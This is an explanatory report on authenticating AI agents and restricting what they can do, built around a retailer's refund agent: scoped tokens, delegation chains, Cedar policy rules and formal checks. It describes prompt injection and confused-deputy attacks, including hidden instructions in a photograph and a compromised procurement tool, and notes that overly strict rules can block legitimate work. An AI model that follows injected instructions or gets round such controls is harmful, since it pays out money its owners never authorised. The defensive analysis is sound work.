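Suppose a customer asks the retailer for $40 back on order 123. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how agents can use existing standards for this kind of request. The authors work for six technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. At the retailer, their advice might work like this:

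| Step | Credential presented | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login | The customer presents a passkey to the authorisation server | She agrees that the agent may handle her refund, and the server sends the agent a one-time code through her browser |
| 2. Token request | The agent presents the code and its own short-lived credential to the authorisation server | The server gives the agent an access token for the refund service |
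| 3. Tool call | The agent presents the access token to the refund service | The service checks the token, the order and the amount |
| 4. Inside the refund service | The service swaps the access token for a transaction token, which its components present to each other | Each component rejects any change to the order or the amount |
| 5. Payment | The refund service presents a new access token, valid only for the payment system | The payment system pays $40 |

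In simplified form, the access token from step 2 might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-789",
  "client_id": "refund-agent",
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": "14:05"
}
```

In the token, `sub` (subject) is the person the agent is acting for, and `client_id` is the agent. The `aud` (audience) field is the only system that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. The refund service needs the customer's identity to check that order 123 is hers, and the agent's identity to apply the $100 limit.

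The agent's right to spend the retailer's money has to come from the retailer, because the customer doesn't have that right herself. Her identity only limits the agent to her own orders. A calendar assistant, by contrast, can get all its rights over a person's calendar from that person.

The language model handles none of these credentials. It proposes a refund as text, and the program around it attaches the token. Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model access to credentials, since a prompt injection could cause it to reveal them. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives the same advice but notes that many real systems fall short, for example by passing keys into the code that connects the model to its tools. Auth0 sells identity software, so it benefits when companies take the problem seriously. Even if the token is hidden, a malicious message can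 still cause the model to propose a refund, and the program will attach a valid token to it.

In step 5, the refund service gets a new token instead of forwarding the agent's. If services passed tokens along, an attacker who broke into one could use its tokens at others. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires a tool's server to check that each token was meant for it, and not to accept or pass on any others.

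### Three ways to give an agent access

The refund above assumes that the agent has its own identity. Many companies use one of two simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Quick to set up, and works when no user is present | Every program with the key has all the account's rights | The shared account |
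| The user's full rights | The agent cannot do anything the user couldn't | The agent has rights that its task doesn't require | The user |
| Own identity with limited rights | The company can set, trace and withdraw one agent's rights | More work to set up and maintain | The agent and the person it acts for |

A service account is an account for software instead of a person. The retailer may already have one that its website and call-centre software use to reach the payment system, and giving the agent that account's key would take little work. But the call centre pays $800 refunds, so the agent could pay them too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. If someone stole this key, the retailer could not cancel it without also cutting off the website and the call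 centre.

Borrowing a user's rights makes more sense for an employee's assistant. If she cannot open the payroll files, neither can her agent, and nobody has to design a new set of permissions. However, people use their rights selectively. A supervisor who may refund $500 still thinks about each case, but an agent with all her rights could refund $500 whenever its model proposed it. The log would record the payment as hers, and she might struggle to prove otherwise. IMDA adds that current authentication systems, which are generally built around a single individual, work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. Borrowed rights would not work at all for the retailer's agent, because customers have no right to issue themselves refunds.

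With its own identity, the agent can have exactly the rights on the retailer's list. IMDA recommends linking each identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. The agencies recommend keeping a central register of agents and their approved roles, and having systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Someone should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running.

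An agent's identity consists of a name and a way to prove it. The refund agent's name might be "spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent", in the format of SPIFFE, an established standard for naming programs. The agent proves that it owns the name with a cryptographic key, which the company's platform issues when the agent starts. Before issuing the key, the platform can check that the software is the approved version and is running in the expected place. The platform issues and renews these credentials automatically, which partly answers Oswal and Cadeddu's point that agents can start and stop faster than a company can register them. The checks cover the software but not the model's decisions, so an approved agent that follows a malicious message would still pass them.

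Kasselman and colleagues consider fixed API keys unsuitable for agents. These keys are long passwords that many programs use to reach each other. Anyone who copies a key can use it, it doesn't identify the agent, and it usually stays valid for a long time because replacing it is awkward.

### Why common scopes are too broad

An agent with its own identity can still have too much power. Auth0 describes a support agent that should issue only small goodwill refunds. The only scope that covers refunds is "billing:write", which also lets the agent change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. When a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the access system doesn't stop the agent from paying it.

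The invented retailer decided not to give its agent a tool for changing the card that receives a refund. But a token with "billing:write" would still allow that change, and anyone who stole it could send the request straight to the billing system. The retailer therefore also has to remove that right from the token.

A company could create narrower scopes, such as "refunds:up-to-100", but these multiply quickly. Three ranges of amounts, four reasons for a refund and five countries would require 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 scopes. Cutting the limit from $100 to $50 during a wave of fraud would require new scopes and new tokens. Auth0 instead recommends keeping such limits in central rules that software checks for each request.

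The Model Context Protocol offers a partial solution. A tool's server can require different scopes depending on the details of a request, so the refund service could require an additional scope, "refunds:large", for a $200 refund. If the agent's token lacks that scope, the service refuses the request and returns the scope's name. The agent's software can then request a broader token from the authorisation server, a process called step-up authorisation.

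The protocol has the software request its earlier scopes together with the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. If a supervisor approved one $200 refund this way, the agent would hold a token that allowed other large refunds until the token expired. In *Provable Authority*, by contrast, Jane's approval covers a single payment. Step-up authorisation suits an agent that needs a new kind of access for the rest of its task, but an approval for one payment needs a narrower credential.

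### Credentials for a single task

The simplest way to narrow a credential is to make it expire sooner. Suppose a thief steals a token that allows refunds of up to $100 on any order, and the thief can send one request a second. If the token expires after five minutes, the thief has time for 300 refunds, worth up to $30,000. A key that stays valid for 90 days would give the thief 25,920 times as long. Short lifetimes greatly reduce the damage, but $30,000 is still a lot to lose from one token.

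Expiry also doesn't help much when an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens. Auth0 therefore recommends checking the company's rules again before issuing each token. In the agencies' scenario of the compromised scheduling component, the attacker could reach account functions because the agent relied on permissions that the organisation had checked only when the agent started.

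The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents' tasks may run for long periods and require additional rights along the way. A refund, for example, may have to wait two days for the warehouse to receive a coat, by which time a five-minute access token will have expired. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. A stolen refresh token could undo much of the benefit of short-lived access tokens, so the retailer should keep refresh tokens outside the agent. Auth0 sells a storage service that does this and gives the agent only short-lived tokens.

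#### Naming the order and the amount

A token can also be limited to one payment. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth 2.0, lets a program ask for permission in a structured form instead of using only scopes. The refund agent's request might contain:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "123",
  "amount": "40.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The authorisation server can check these details against the retailer's rules and include them in the token. The refund service then compares the token with the payment request it receives. If the service accepts each token only once, someone who steals this token can trigger at most one $40 refund on order 123.

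The same method works for refunds that need approval. In Auth0's example, a person gets a request on their phone to approve a $2,000 refund to Jane Doe for a particular order. If they agree, the agent receives a token for that action only. Kasselman and colleagues insist that clicking "approve" in the agent's own interface isn't enough. The authorisation server has to make the final decision, because a faulty or compromised agent could report a click that never happened. They also acknowledge that the standard for sending such approval requests doesn't work well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

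For this precision, the retailer has to define what a "refund" request contains, and both the authorisation server and the refund service have to check it. If the service ignores the amount, including it in the token has no effect. An outside payment company may not support these requests, in which case the retailer would have to check the amount in its own refund service before contacting that company.

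Transaction tokens, which the refund service uses in step 4, address a different risk. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it to start a new payment or increase the amount. A transaction token applies to one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker cannot reuse it in this way. But if the agent mistakenly requested $90 when the customer was owed $40, the token would fix the amount at $90 for every component.

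#### Recording who the agent acts for

In token exchange, which the IETF has published as RFC 8693, a program hands in one token and receives another for a different purpose. The program can submit one token for the customer and another for itself, and the new token can then identify both. After step 5 of the refund, the payment system might receive:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-789",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-service",
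    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-system"
}
```

"Act" stands for actor. The refund service is making this request, the refund agent acted before it, and both are acting for customer 789. If the token contained only the customer's identity, neither the payment system nor someone investigating a suspicious refund could distinguish the agent's request from one the customer had made herself.

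### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the agencies' procurement scenario, these weaknesses combine when an attacker turns an agent with broad access into a confused deputy. The organisation has several chances to stop the attack.

| What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|
| The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at launch | Check the agent's rights again at every request |
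| Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces | Require each agent to prove its own rights to the system it wants to use |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool and gains the agent's privileges | Give the tool only credentials that work for its own task |
| The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments | Separate the right to edit contracts from the right to approve payments |
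| The logs look legitimate because the agent took the actions | Record who or what started each request, as well as the agent |

The agencies do not specify how the compromised tool gains the agent's privileges, and the right defence depends on this. If the agent had given the tool a token that also worked for the finance system, the attacker could use it there. A token with a single audience would stop that attack, because the finance system would reject a token meant for the tool.

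The attacker could also leave the tokens alone and have the tool return text that leads the model to approve a payment. The agent would then send the request itself with a valid token for the finance system, so the audience check would pass. To stop this, the finance system has to check who the agent is acting for. If an employee with no right to approve payments had started the task, the system could refuse the payment even though the agent had that right.

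This defence works only when a person is behind the request, but the organisation in the scenario lets the agent manage procurement on its own. Without a user, the token identifies only the agent, so the agent's own rights are the only limit. An agent that works unattended therefore needs narrower rights than one that works for a particular employee. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, which would at least force the attacker to pass another check before each payment.

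The retailer could face a simpler version if a customer asks for a refund on order 456, which belongs to someone else. With a shared service account, the refund service would receive a valid request from a trusted account and might pay it. If the token carries the customer's identity, the service can check who owns the order and refuse the refund. The check doesn't help if a customer lies about damage to a coat she bought, because she is entitled to request that refund and only her evidence is false.

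### Passing rights to sub-agents

An agent can delegate work to other agents, often called sub-agents. The refund agent might have one examine photographs of a damaged coat. That sub-agent needs access to the photographs for that one order, but it doesn't need to pay refunds or read the customer's address.

The basic rule is that rights may shrink along the chain but must never grow. If G₁ is the set of actions that the retailer permits the refund agent, G₂ the set that the refund agent passes on to its sub-agent, and so on, the last agent's rights are:

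Rₙ = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it appears in every set. For amounts, the lowest limit applies. If the refund agent may pay $100 and tells a sub-agent that it may pay $500, the sub-agent can still pay only $100. A sub-agent's access should also expire no later than that of the agent that created it.

IMDA applies the same principle to people, who should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also recommends that agents generally not be able to transfer their rights. This need not rule out sub-agents if each gets a new, narrower credential instead of a copy of its parent's token. The agencies advise organisations to prohibit unapproved delegation that has no expiry time or record of who granted what to whom.

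A token can record the whole delegation chain correctly and still give a sub-agent more rights than its parent. Under RFC 8693, a system bases its access decision on the person and the program currently acting, and treats earlier programs in the chain as information only. The standard also leaves the authorisation server to decide how broad the new token should be, so a badly configured server could grant those extra rights. The retailer should test for this by having a sub-agent request a right that its parent lacks.

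Even perfect enforcement leaves a gap, because sub-agents send results back to their parent agents. If an attacker hides instructions in a photograph, the sub-agent might report that head office has approved a $90 refund. The sub-agent isn't allowed to issue refunds, but its parent, the refund agent, is, so the parent becomes the confused deputy. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can affect both. The refund agent should treat the report as unverified information, like a customer's complaint. Restricting the sub-agent to a fixed set of answers, such as "damage visible" or "damage not visible", would make such an attack harder.

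The shrinking rule also applies to each agent separately, so ten sub-agents with a $100 limit each could pay $1,000 in total. Preventing that requires a shared running total of their payments.

### A payroll agent with a payment ceiling in its credential

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data-privacy infrastructure, gives narrow credentials to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to the company's account in IMDA's framework, the agent calculates salaries and mandatory contributions, checks expense claims and pays the staff.

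Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that is valid only for that run. It states which employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates and the limits on expenses. It also caps the combined bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. With base salaries of $500,000 and a 5% margin, for example, the agent could transfer no more than $525,000.

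All of the agent's actions pass through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that isolates data and code from the rest of the computer. This environment checks each action against the agent's credential, blocks any that exceed its limits and records the attempt. Salary figures and bank details stay inside the environment, and the agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problems. An attacker who tricked the agent into revealing everything it had received would therefore not obtain anyone's salary.

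The design puts a person's decision into the credential that the software enforces, so the written and enforced limits are the same. It suits payroll especially well because the company knows roughly what it will pay each month. The retailer could not set such a tight ceiling on refunds, since refund requests can rise sharply after a holiday or a faulty delivery.

However, the ceiling limits only the total. In the $500,000 example, the agent could overpay one employee by $5,000 without reaching it, so the company also depends on the checks for individual salaries and expenses. The director could also approve the wrong ceiling, and the hardware would still enforce it. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in the technology and doesn't report how many actions the system has blocked or how many errors got through, so its account shows how such a credential can work but not how well it performs.

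### The state of the standards

OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards, but several newer specifications for agents are still drafts. OAuth 2.1, which updates OAuth 2.0, reached draft 16 in September 2026 (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*), and the working group aims to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. Transaction tokens were at draft 08 in March 2026, according to the listing *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. An IETF working group has adopted the advice from Kasselman and colleagues, and a new draft replaced their version in September.

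The Model Context Protocol's current rules date from 28 July 2026 and build on draft 13 of OAuth 2.1. Authorisation remains optional, so a company cannot assume that a tool checks tokens just because it supports the protocol. The rules don't cover tools that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly. Those tools should take their credentials from the local environment, where Auth0 warns that developers often leave long-lived keys.

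For employees' agents, the Model Context Protocol project has declared its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable. The extension lets administrators decide which tools people may use, and employees get access when they log in. Without it, each employee has to approve access to each tool separately, and the security team has no central control. Okta is the first login provider to support the extension, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code are among the first applications.

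The extension relies on a method that was still a draft in May (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*), so companies that adopt it early may have to update their software. It also bases access on the employee's groups and roles, which brings back some of the problems of borrowed rights. A supervisor's assistant could receive her authority to refund $500 even if it only needed to summarise complaints. However, the method lets each tool's authorisation server decide which rights to grant, so the retailer could still give the assistant read-only access.

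Standards are less settled for chains of agents, which IMDA lists among the cases that current identity systems handle poorly. An early individual draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover delegation through multiple agents. The retailer can avoid most of these gaps because its refund agent works mainly with in-house systems, where the retailer can apply the published standards consistently. A company whose agents pass work to other companies' agents has to agree with each company on how to record the chain and who checks that rights don't grow along it.

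## Writing rules that are checked before each tool call

An access token can prove that a request comes from the refund agent, but the retailer still has to record the agent's $100 refund limit somewhere. It can do this in a policy engine, software outside the language model that checks each proposed tool call against written rules and allows or denies it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells such an engine as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents, and uses similar refund rules to explain it.

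### Why an instruction cannot enforce a limit

The quickest way to set the limit is to add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "Never refund more than $100 without approval." The model will usually comply, but a prompt injection can get around the sentence, as AWS notes in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The sentence also doesn't change the payment software, which will still pay $400 if the model requests it.

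*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this kind of rule a "Pretty Please" request and advises against relying on it wherever software could enforce the rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such requests fail. They ran an agent on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with the policy only in the agent's instructions. Of the tool calls that changed something, 31% broke the policy clauses the researchers checked. The agent used a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

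Even a very obedient model will break a limit eventually if it handles enough requests. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes the chief executive of AWS, Matt Garman, who puts the chance of success at about 35% when an agent with a 0.1% error rate repeats its loop 1,000 times. The exact figure is slightly higher:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. If the model broke the $100 limit on one request in 1,000, the retailer would have a 37% chance of getting through a day without a breach. This assumes that errors are independent, but an attacker who finds a message that gets the model to break the limit can send it again.

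The limit is still worth including in the agent's instructions, because the agent will then waste less time proposing refunds that the engine refuses.

### From the tool call to the payment system

A company can build checks into the software behind each tool. AWS accepts that such checks are more robust than instructions, but says they are hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools and services. It therefore puts a gateway between agents and their tools, which gets a decision from a policy engine on every tool call. AWS released the engine for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can change the rules without modifying the agent's code.

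AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how this arrangement handles a $450 refund. The agent sends an access token and a tool call, and the gateway combines them into an authorisation request with four parts.

| Part | Where the gateway gets it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | The access token | user-123, with the username "refund-agent" |
| Action (what they want to do) | The name of the tool | Process a refund |
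| Resource (what they want to use) | The gateway itself | The refund gateway |
| Context (the details) | The arguments that the model wrote | Order 12345, $450 |

The engine checks this request against its rules. If it allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the refund tool, which has the payment system issue the refund. If it denies the call, the refund tool never receives it.

The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't waste time trying to use it. The rules still need to deny hidden tools, because an attacker's message could supply a tool's name.

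A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also had a key to the payment system, it could issue a $4,000 refund without having the request checked against the gateway's rules. The retailer's payment system should therefore accept refund requests only from the refund service, and the refund service should accept the agent's requests only through the gateway.

The wrong settings can also make the gateway useless. AWS's engine has a log-only mode, which records the calls it would have denied but lets them all through. This is useful for a trial, but a company that forgets to change the setting has no protection. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* leaves out a login check to keep the exercise simple, and its rule allows any caller to request a refund below $1,000. The tutorial tells readers to add a login check before real use. A developer who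 copied the tutorial but skipped that step would let anyone who found the gateway's address request such a refund.

### Amazon's refund rule

AWS writes these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that it developed for access decisions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from two requirements for a refund tool: only the user John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". A simplified version of the rule looks like this:

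```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == "process_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.username == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets contain the scope: any logged-in user, the refund tool and the refund gateway. The condition after `when` narrows this to John and to certain amounts. The symbol `&&` means "and".

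The rule doesn't match the requirement. It uses `<` ("less than"), so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The rule should use `<=` ("less than or equal to"). The error does little harm, because it blocks only one amount and staff could still pay it. But it shows how easily an enforced limit can differ from the written one, even in a two-line example by the company that designed the language.

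Cedar combines rules in a simple way:

| Does a permit rule match? | Does a forbid rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deny |
| Yes | No | Allow |
| No | Yes | Deny |
| Yes | Yes | Deny |

The first row is default deny. If the retailer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool. The last row means a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules, regardless of their order, so a security team can add a prohibition without first reading every permission other teams have written.

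A forbid rule can also cancel more than its author intended. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule lets gold customers get refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they prevent gold customers from getting any refund.

### The retailer's rule

The retailer's agent may pay up to and including $100. In the same simplified form, its rule is:

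```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == "pay_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.client_id == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.cents > 0 &&
  context.input.cents <= 10000
};
```

The principal is the customer, because the agent's token lists her as the person the agent is acting for. The rule identifies the agent by the token's `client_id`.

Amounts are in whole cents because Cedar does not support floating-point numbers, the format most software uses for fractions, and whole cents are simpler than Cedar's decimal type. The condition `cents > 0` blocks negative amounts. Without it, a refund of −$50 would satisfy the limit, and some payment software might then charge the customer $50.

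The retailer can test the rule just below, at and just above the limit:

| Request | Cents | Decision with `<=` (correct) | Decision with `<` (Amazon's slip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 9,900 | Allow | Allow |
| $100 | 10,000 | Allow | Deny |
| $101 | 10,100 | Deny | Deny |

Only the $100 test reveals the mistake. AWS's tutorial checks its $1,000 limit with requests for $500 and $2,000, which would give the same results with `<` or `<=`. Mutation testing can find such gaps, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends it for rules of this kind. The tester introduces a small error into a rule, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are too weak.

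A forbid rule is convenient for temporary restrictions. During a wave of fraud, the retailer could add a rule that forbids the agent from refunding more than $50. A $40 refund would still go through, but a $75 refund would match both the permit rule and the forbid rule, so the engine would deny it. When the fraud subsides, the retailer can delete the forbid rule to restore the old limit.

### Refunds that need approval

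Cedar's only answers are allow and deny, but a $200 refund has to wait for a person. The retailer can solve this by giving the agent a second tool, `propose_refund`, which adds a request to the staff's queue and pays nothing. Each tool has its own rule:

| Amount | `pay_refund` | `propose_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Allow | Deny |
| $200 | Deny | Allow |
| $800 | Deny | Deny |

The agent can still pass an $800 request, or a $40 request it finds doubtful, to staff as an ordinary case. If an employee approves the $200 refund, the approval software sends the payment request under its own identity, so the retailer never needs a rule that lets the agent itself pay $200.

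Other engines have approval built in. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source program for running agents on a person's own computer or inside another application. It gives one of three answers to each tool call: allow, prompt or deny. "Prompt" means that the program asks a person to confirm the action. It reaches its answer in this order:

1. It denies actions that its built-in safety checks class as unsafe.
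2. If the agent is in read-only mode, it denies any tool that could change something.
3. It denies anything that the restrictions for this particular task forbid.
4. It applies the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. If there is none, it applies the first matching rule for the agent's current mode.
6. If still no rule matches, it prompts when the tool's settings require confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

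With three answers, the retailer would need only one refund tool, but the order of the rules would matter. If the retailer put "allow refunds" above "prompt for refunds over $100", the first rule would match and the agent would pay a $400 refund without approval. In Cedar, the retailer could write the rules in any order.

The last step is also more permissive than Cedar's default deny. Agentao rejects calls to unknown tools, but a known tool can run without a matching rule if nobody has marked it as requiring confirmation. A company using Agentao for refunds should add a final rule that denies everything else.

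Prompting for approval works best when someone is at the screen to respond, as a programmer often is while using a coding agent. The retailer's employees may not look at a $200 request for several hours, so an approval queue suits them better.

### What the engine cannot know from the call

Suppose the agent requests a $90 refund on order 123, for which the customer paid only $60. The rule allows the refund because $90 is below the limit. The engine cannot detect the mistake from the call, because the model supplied both the order number and the amount, and either could be wrong.

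AWS draws this distinction in an example about discounts. Its rule checks the customer's tier, which comes from the access token and which the model cannot change. It also checks the number of items, which comes from the model's tool call. The engine can reject a quantity outside the permitted range, but it cannot check from the call whether a permitted quantity is correct.

One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. If the model wrote the wrong date, perhaps because a customer had lied about it, the rule would allow a refund on an older order. AWS's overview also lists date comparisons as unsupported, so a retailer using this rule would have to check whether its version of the engine accepts it.

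A trusted system therefore has to look up the facts:

| Question | Trusted source |
|---|---|
| Does this customer own the order? | The order database and the customer's identity in the token |
| How much can she still get back? | The payment record, minus earlier refunds |
| Where should the money go? | The card or account that paid for the order |
| Is the request in time? | The delivery date in the order database |
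| Is the coat damaged? | No database has the answer. Someone has to examine a photograph or the coat |

The retailer's refund service can perform the first four checks after the gateway has allowed the call. For the amount *a* that the agent requests, the full condition is:

0 < *a* ≤ min($100, amount paid − amount already refunded)

The function "min" takes the smaller of the two values. If a customer paid $60 and has already received $20, the agent can refund at most $40.

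Such checks can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short pieces of code to compare a tool call's arguments with the database before the call runs. Yu and colleagues' system takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. A user's message is good evidence of what she requested or agreed to, but it doesn't prove other claims she makes, such as that a coat arrived damaged.

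The retailer can also have the model supply fewer facts. IMDA recommends that tools require strict input formats. A refund tool with no field for a card number cannot send money to a thief's card, even if a message causes the model to try. For full refunds, the tool could accept only an order number and calculate the amount itself.

### Checking permission at every call

In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, the attacker who took over the scheduling component could reach account functions because the agent reused cached authorisation decisions (stored results of earlier checks). Correct rules would not have helped, because the agent was no longer checking requests against them.

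A cached permission can cause trouble at the retailer without any attacker:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts, and its software stores the answer "refunds up to $100: allowed" |
| 11:00 | The retailer notices a wave of fraud and cuts the limit to $50 |
| 11:05 | The agent requests $90, finds the stored answer, and the refund goes through |
| 18:00 | The agent restarts and its software learns of the new limit |

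For seven hours, the retailer's staff would think the new limit was in force when it wasn't. The agencies recommend deciding each action centrally against current policy, which would apply the new limit at 11:05. Yu and colleagues' system decides in microseconds, so speed is a poor reason to reuse stored decisions.

The facts behind a decision can also become outdated. An agent might propose a $200 refund at 10:00 that an employee approves at 15:00. If the call centre refunded the same order at noon, the customer would be paid twice. The refund service should therefore check the order again immediately before paying, even when a person has approved the refund.

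If every refund depends on the engine, the retailer also has to decide what happens when the engine breaks down. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks all of the agent's actions in that case. Customers would then have to wait for staff, but that is much better than paying every request unchecked.

### Translating a written policy into rules

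Few people in a customer-service or legal department write rules in Cedar, so many tools let them describe a rule in ordinary language and have a language model translate it. In AWS's tutorial, a developer can enter "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars" and receive a Cedar rule. AWS's software first confirms that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, then looks for logical errors, such as conditions that no request could meet.

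In a method developed by Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera, one model writes the rules, software checks their syntax and logic, and a second model judges whether they match the original text. These steps repeat until the rules are good enough. They tried the method on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had converted 23 of those rules by hand, and the automatic method covered substantially more.

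But greater coverage may have made the rules too strict. On the ordinary tasks, the translated rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent without added safeguards tried to change a record. That could be a correct reading of a strict policy, but the researchers measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent could still do its job. A rule set that blocked every change would have scored just as well. The researchers acknowledge that overly strict rules can lead developers to switch off the protection.

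Yu and colleagues found more basic errors in rules that a model had extracted. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before taking any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so the agent could never have started work. Another rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up information such as a flight's status. Software that examined the rules and the tools' descriptions repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

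Errors of meaning are harder to find. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) proposes translating each rule back into English and comparing it with the original sentence. Applied to Amazon's example, this would show "less than $500" next to "$500 or less", and a careful reader would notice the difference. In this method, a person reviews any suspicious rules before they take effect. Each rule also keeps a reference to its source sentence, which would help the retailer maintain its record of which policy clause each limit serves.

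*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent policy wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. A model given only clause 12 could reasonably translate "significant payments" as those above $100, $500 or $5,000, and checking the code could not show which amount the retailer meant. The retailer should therefore have the model translate the requirement approved by the head of customer service, which states the amount.

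A translation can also leave out a condition. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), enforcement cannot recover a condition missing from the written rules. The paper recommends checking that each relevant requirement has at least one rule. This check finds requirements with no rule, but it does not guarantee that an existing rule covers the whole requirement.

### What automated analysis can verify

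A test tries one request at a time. Automated analysis translates a rule into a mathematical formula and searches for any request that would satisfy it. For example, it can check whether the retailer's rule could ever allow the agent to pay more than $100. With *a* as the amount in dollars, such a refund would have to meet this condition:

(0 < *a* ≤ 100) ∧ (*a* > 100)

No number satisfies both parts, so the rule can never allow a refund above $100. Testing a $101 refund would have proved this only for that amount.

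AWS uses this method to check Cedar rules before they take effect. It finds some errors reliably but cannot detect others:

| Error | Example | Can the analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that nobody can meet | The customer must be both gold and platinum | Yes |
| A condition that is always true | The order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Yes |
| One rule cancels another | The permit and forbid rules for gold customers | Yes |
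| A change allows more than before | A narrower exception to a discount rule | Yes, by comparing the old and new rules |
| The wrong limit | `< 500` where the requirement was "$500 or less" | Only if someone states the intended limit separately |
| A missing rule | Nobody wrote a check on who owns the order | Only if someone states the requirement separately |
| A false fact | An identity check wrongly reports "verified" | No |

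Comparing old and new rules is especially useful because people often misjudge what a change does. In AWS's example, a discount rule excluded limited-edition products. A revised version excluded them only in orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the condition looks like a restriction.

For Amazon's refund rule, an analyst could compare the intended condition, *a* ≤ 500, with the actual one, *a* < 500, and find that they disagree only at *a* = 500. But someone would first have to write the intended condition correctly, and whoever made the original mistake might well repeat it.

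AWS is extending this approach with Greenlight, a service it released in preview on 1 December 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers describe the behaviour they want, and the service converts their description into rules and uses mathematical proofs to verify that agents will stay within them. Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

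These proofs are only as good as the rules and assumptions behind them. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not that it is right. He also points out that a rule written for one spelling of a value will not cover another. For example, if the retailer blocked refunds to "gift card" but the tool also accepted "giftcard", the rule would not block refunds to "giftcard". Dickson credits AWS with documenting such limits openly.

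By default, AWS's engine rejects a rule if the analysis finds a problem, but a developer can set it to ignore the findings. The retailer should treat a change to that setting like any other change to the agent's permissions and have someone other than the developer approve it.

### When a model has to judge

Some decisions don't fit a fixed rule. Suppose the retailer wants to offer goodwill payments to customers who had a particularly bad experience. A parcel that arrives two days late may be a minor annoyance, or it may contain a suit for a funeral that has already taken place. If a rule paid $10 for every parcel more than three days late, the customer who ordered the suit would get nothing, and some customers who hadn't noticed a delay would get $10.

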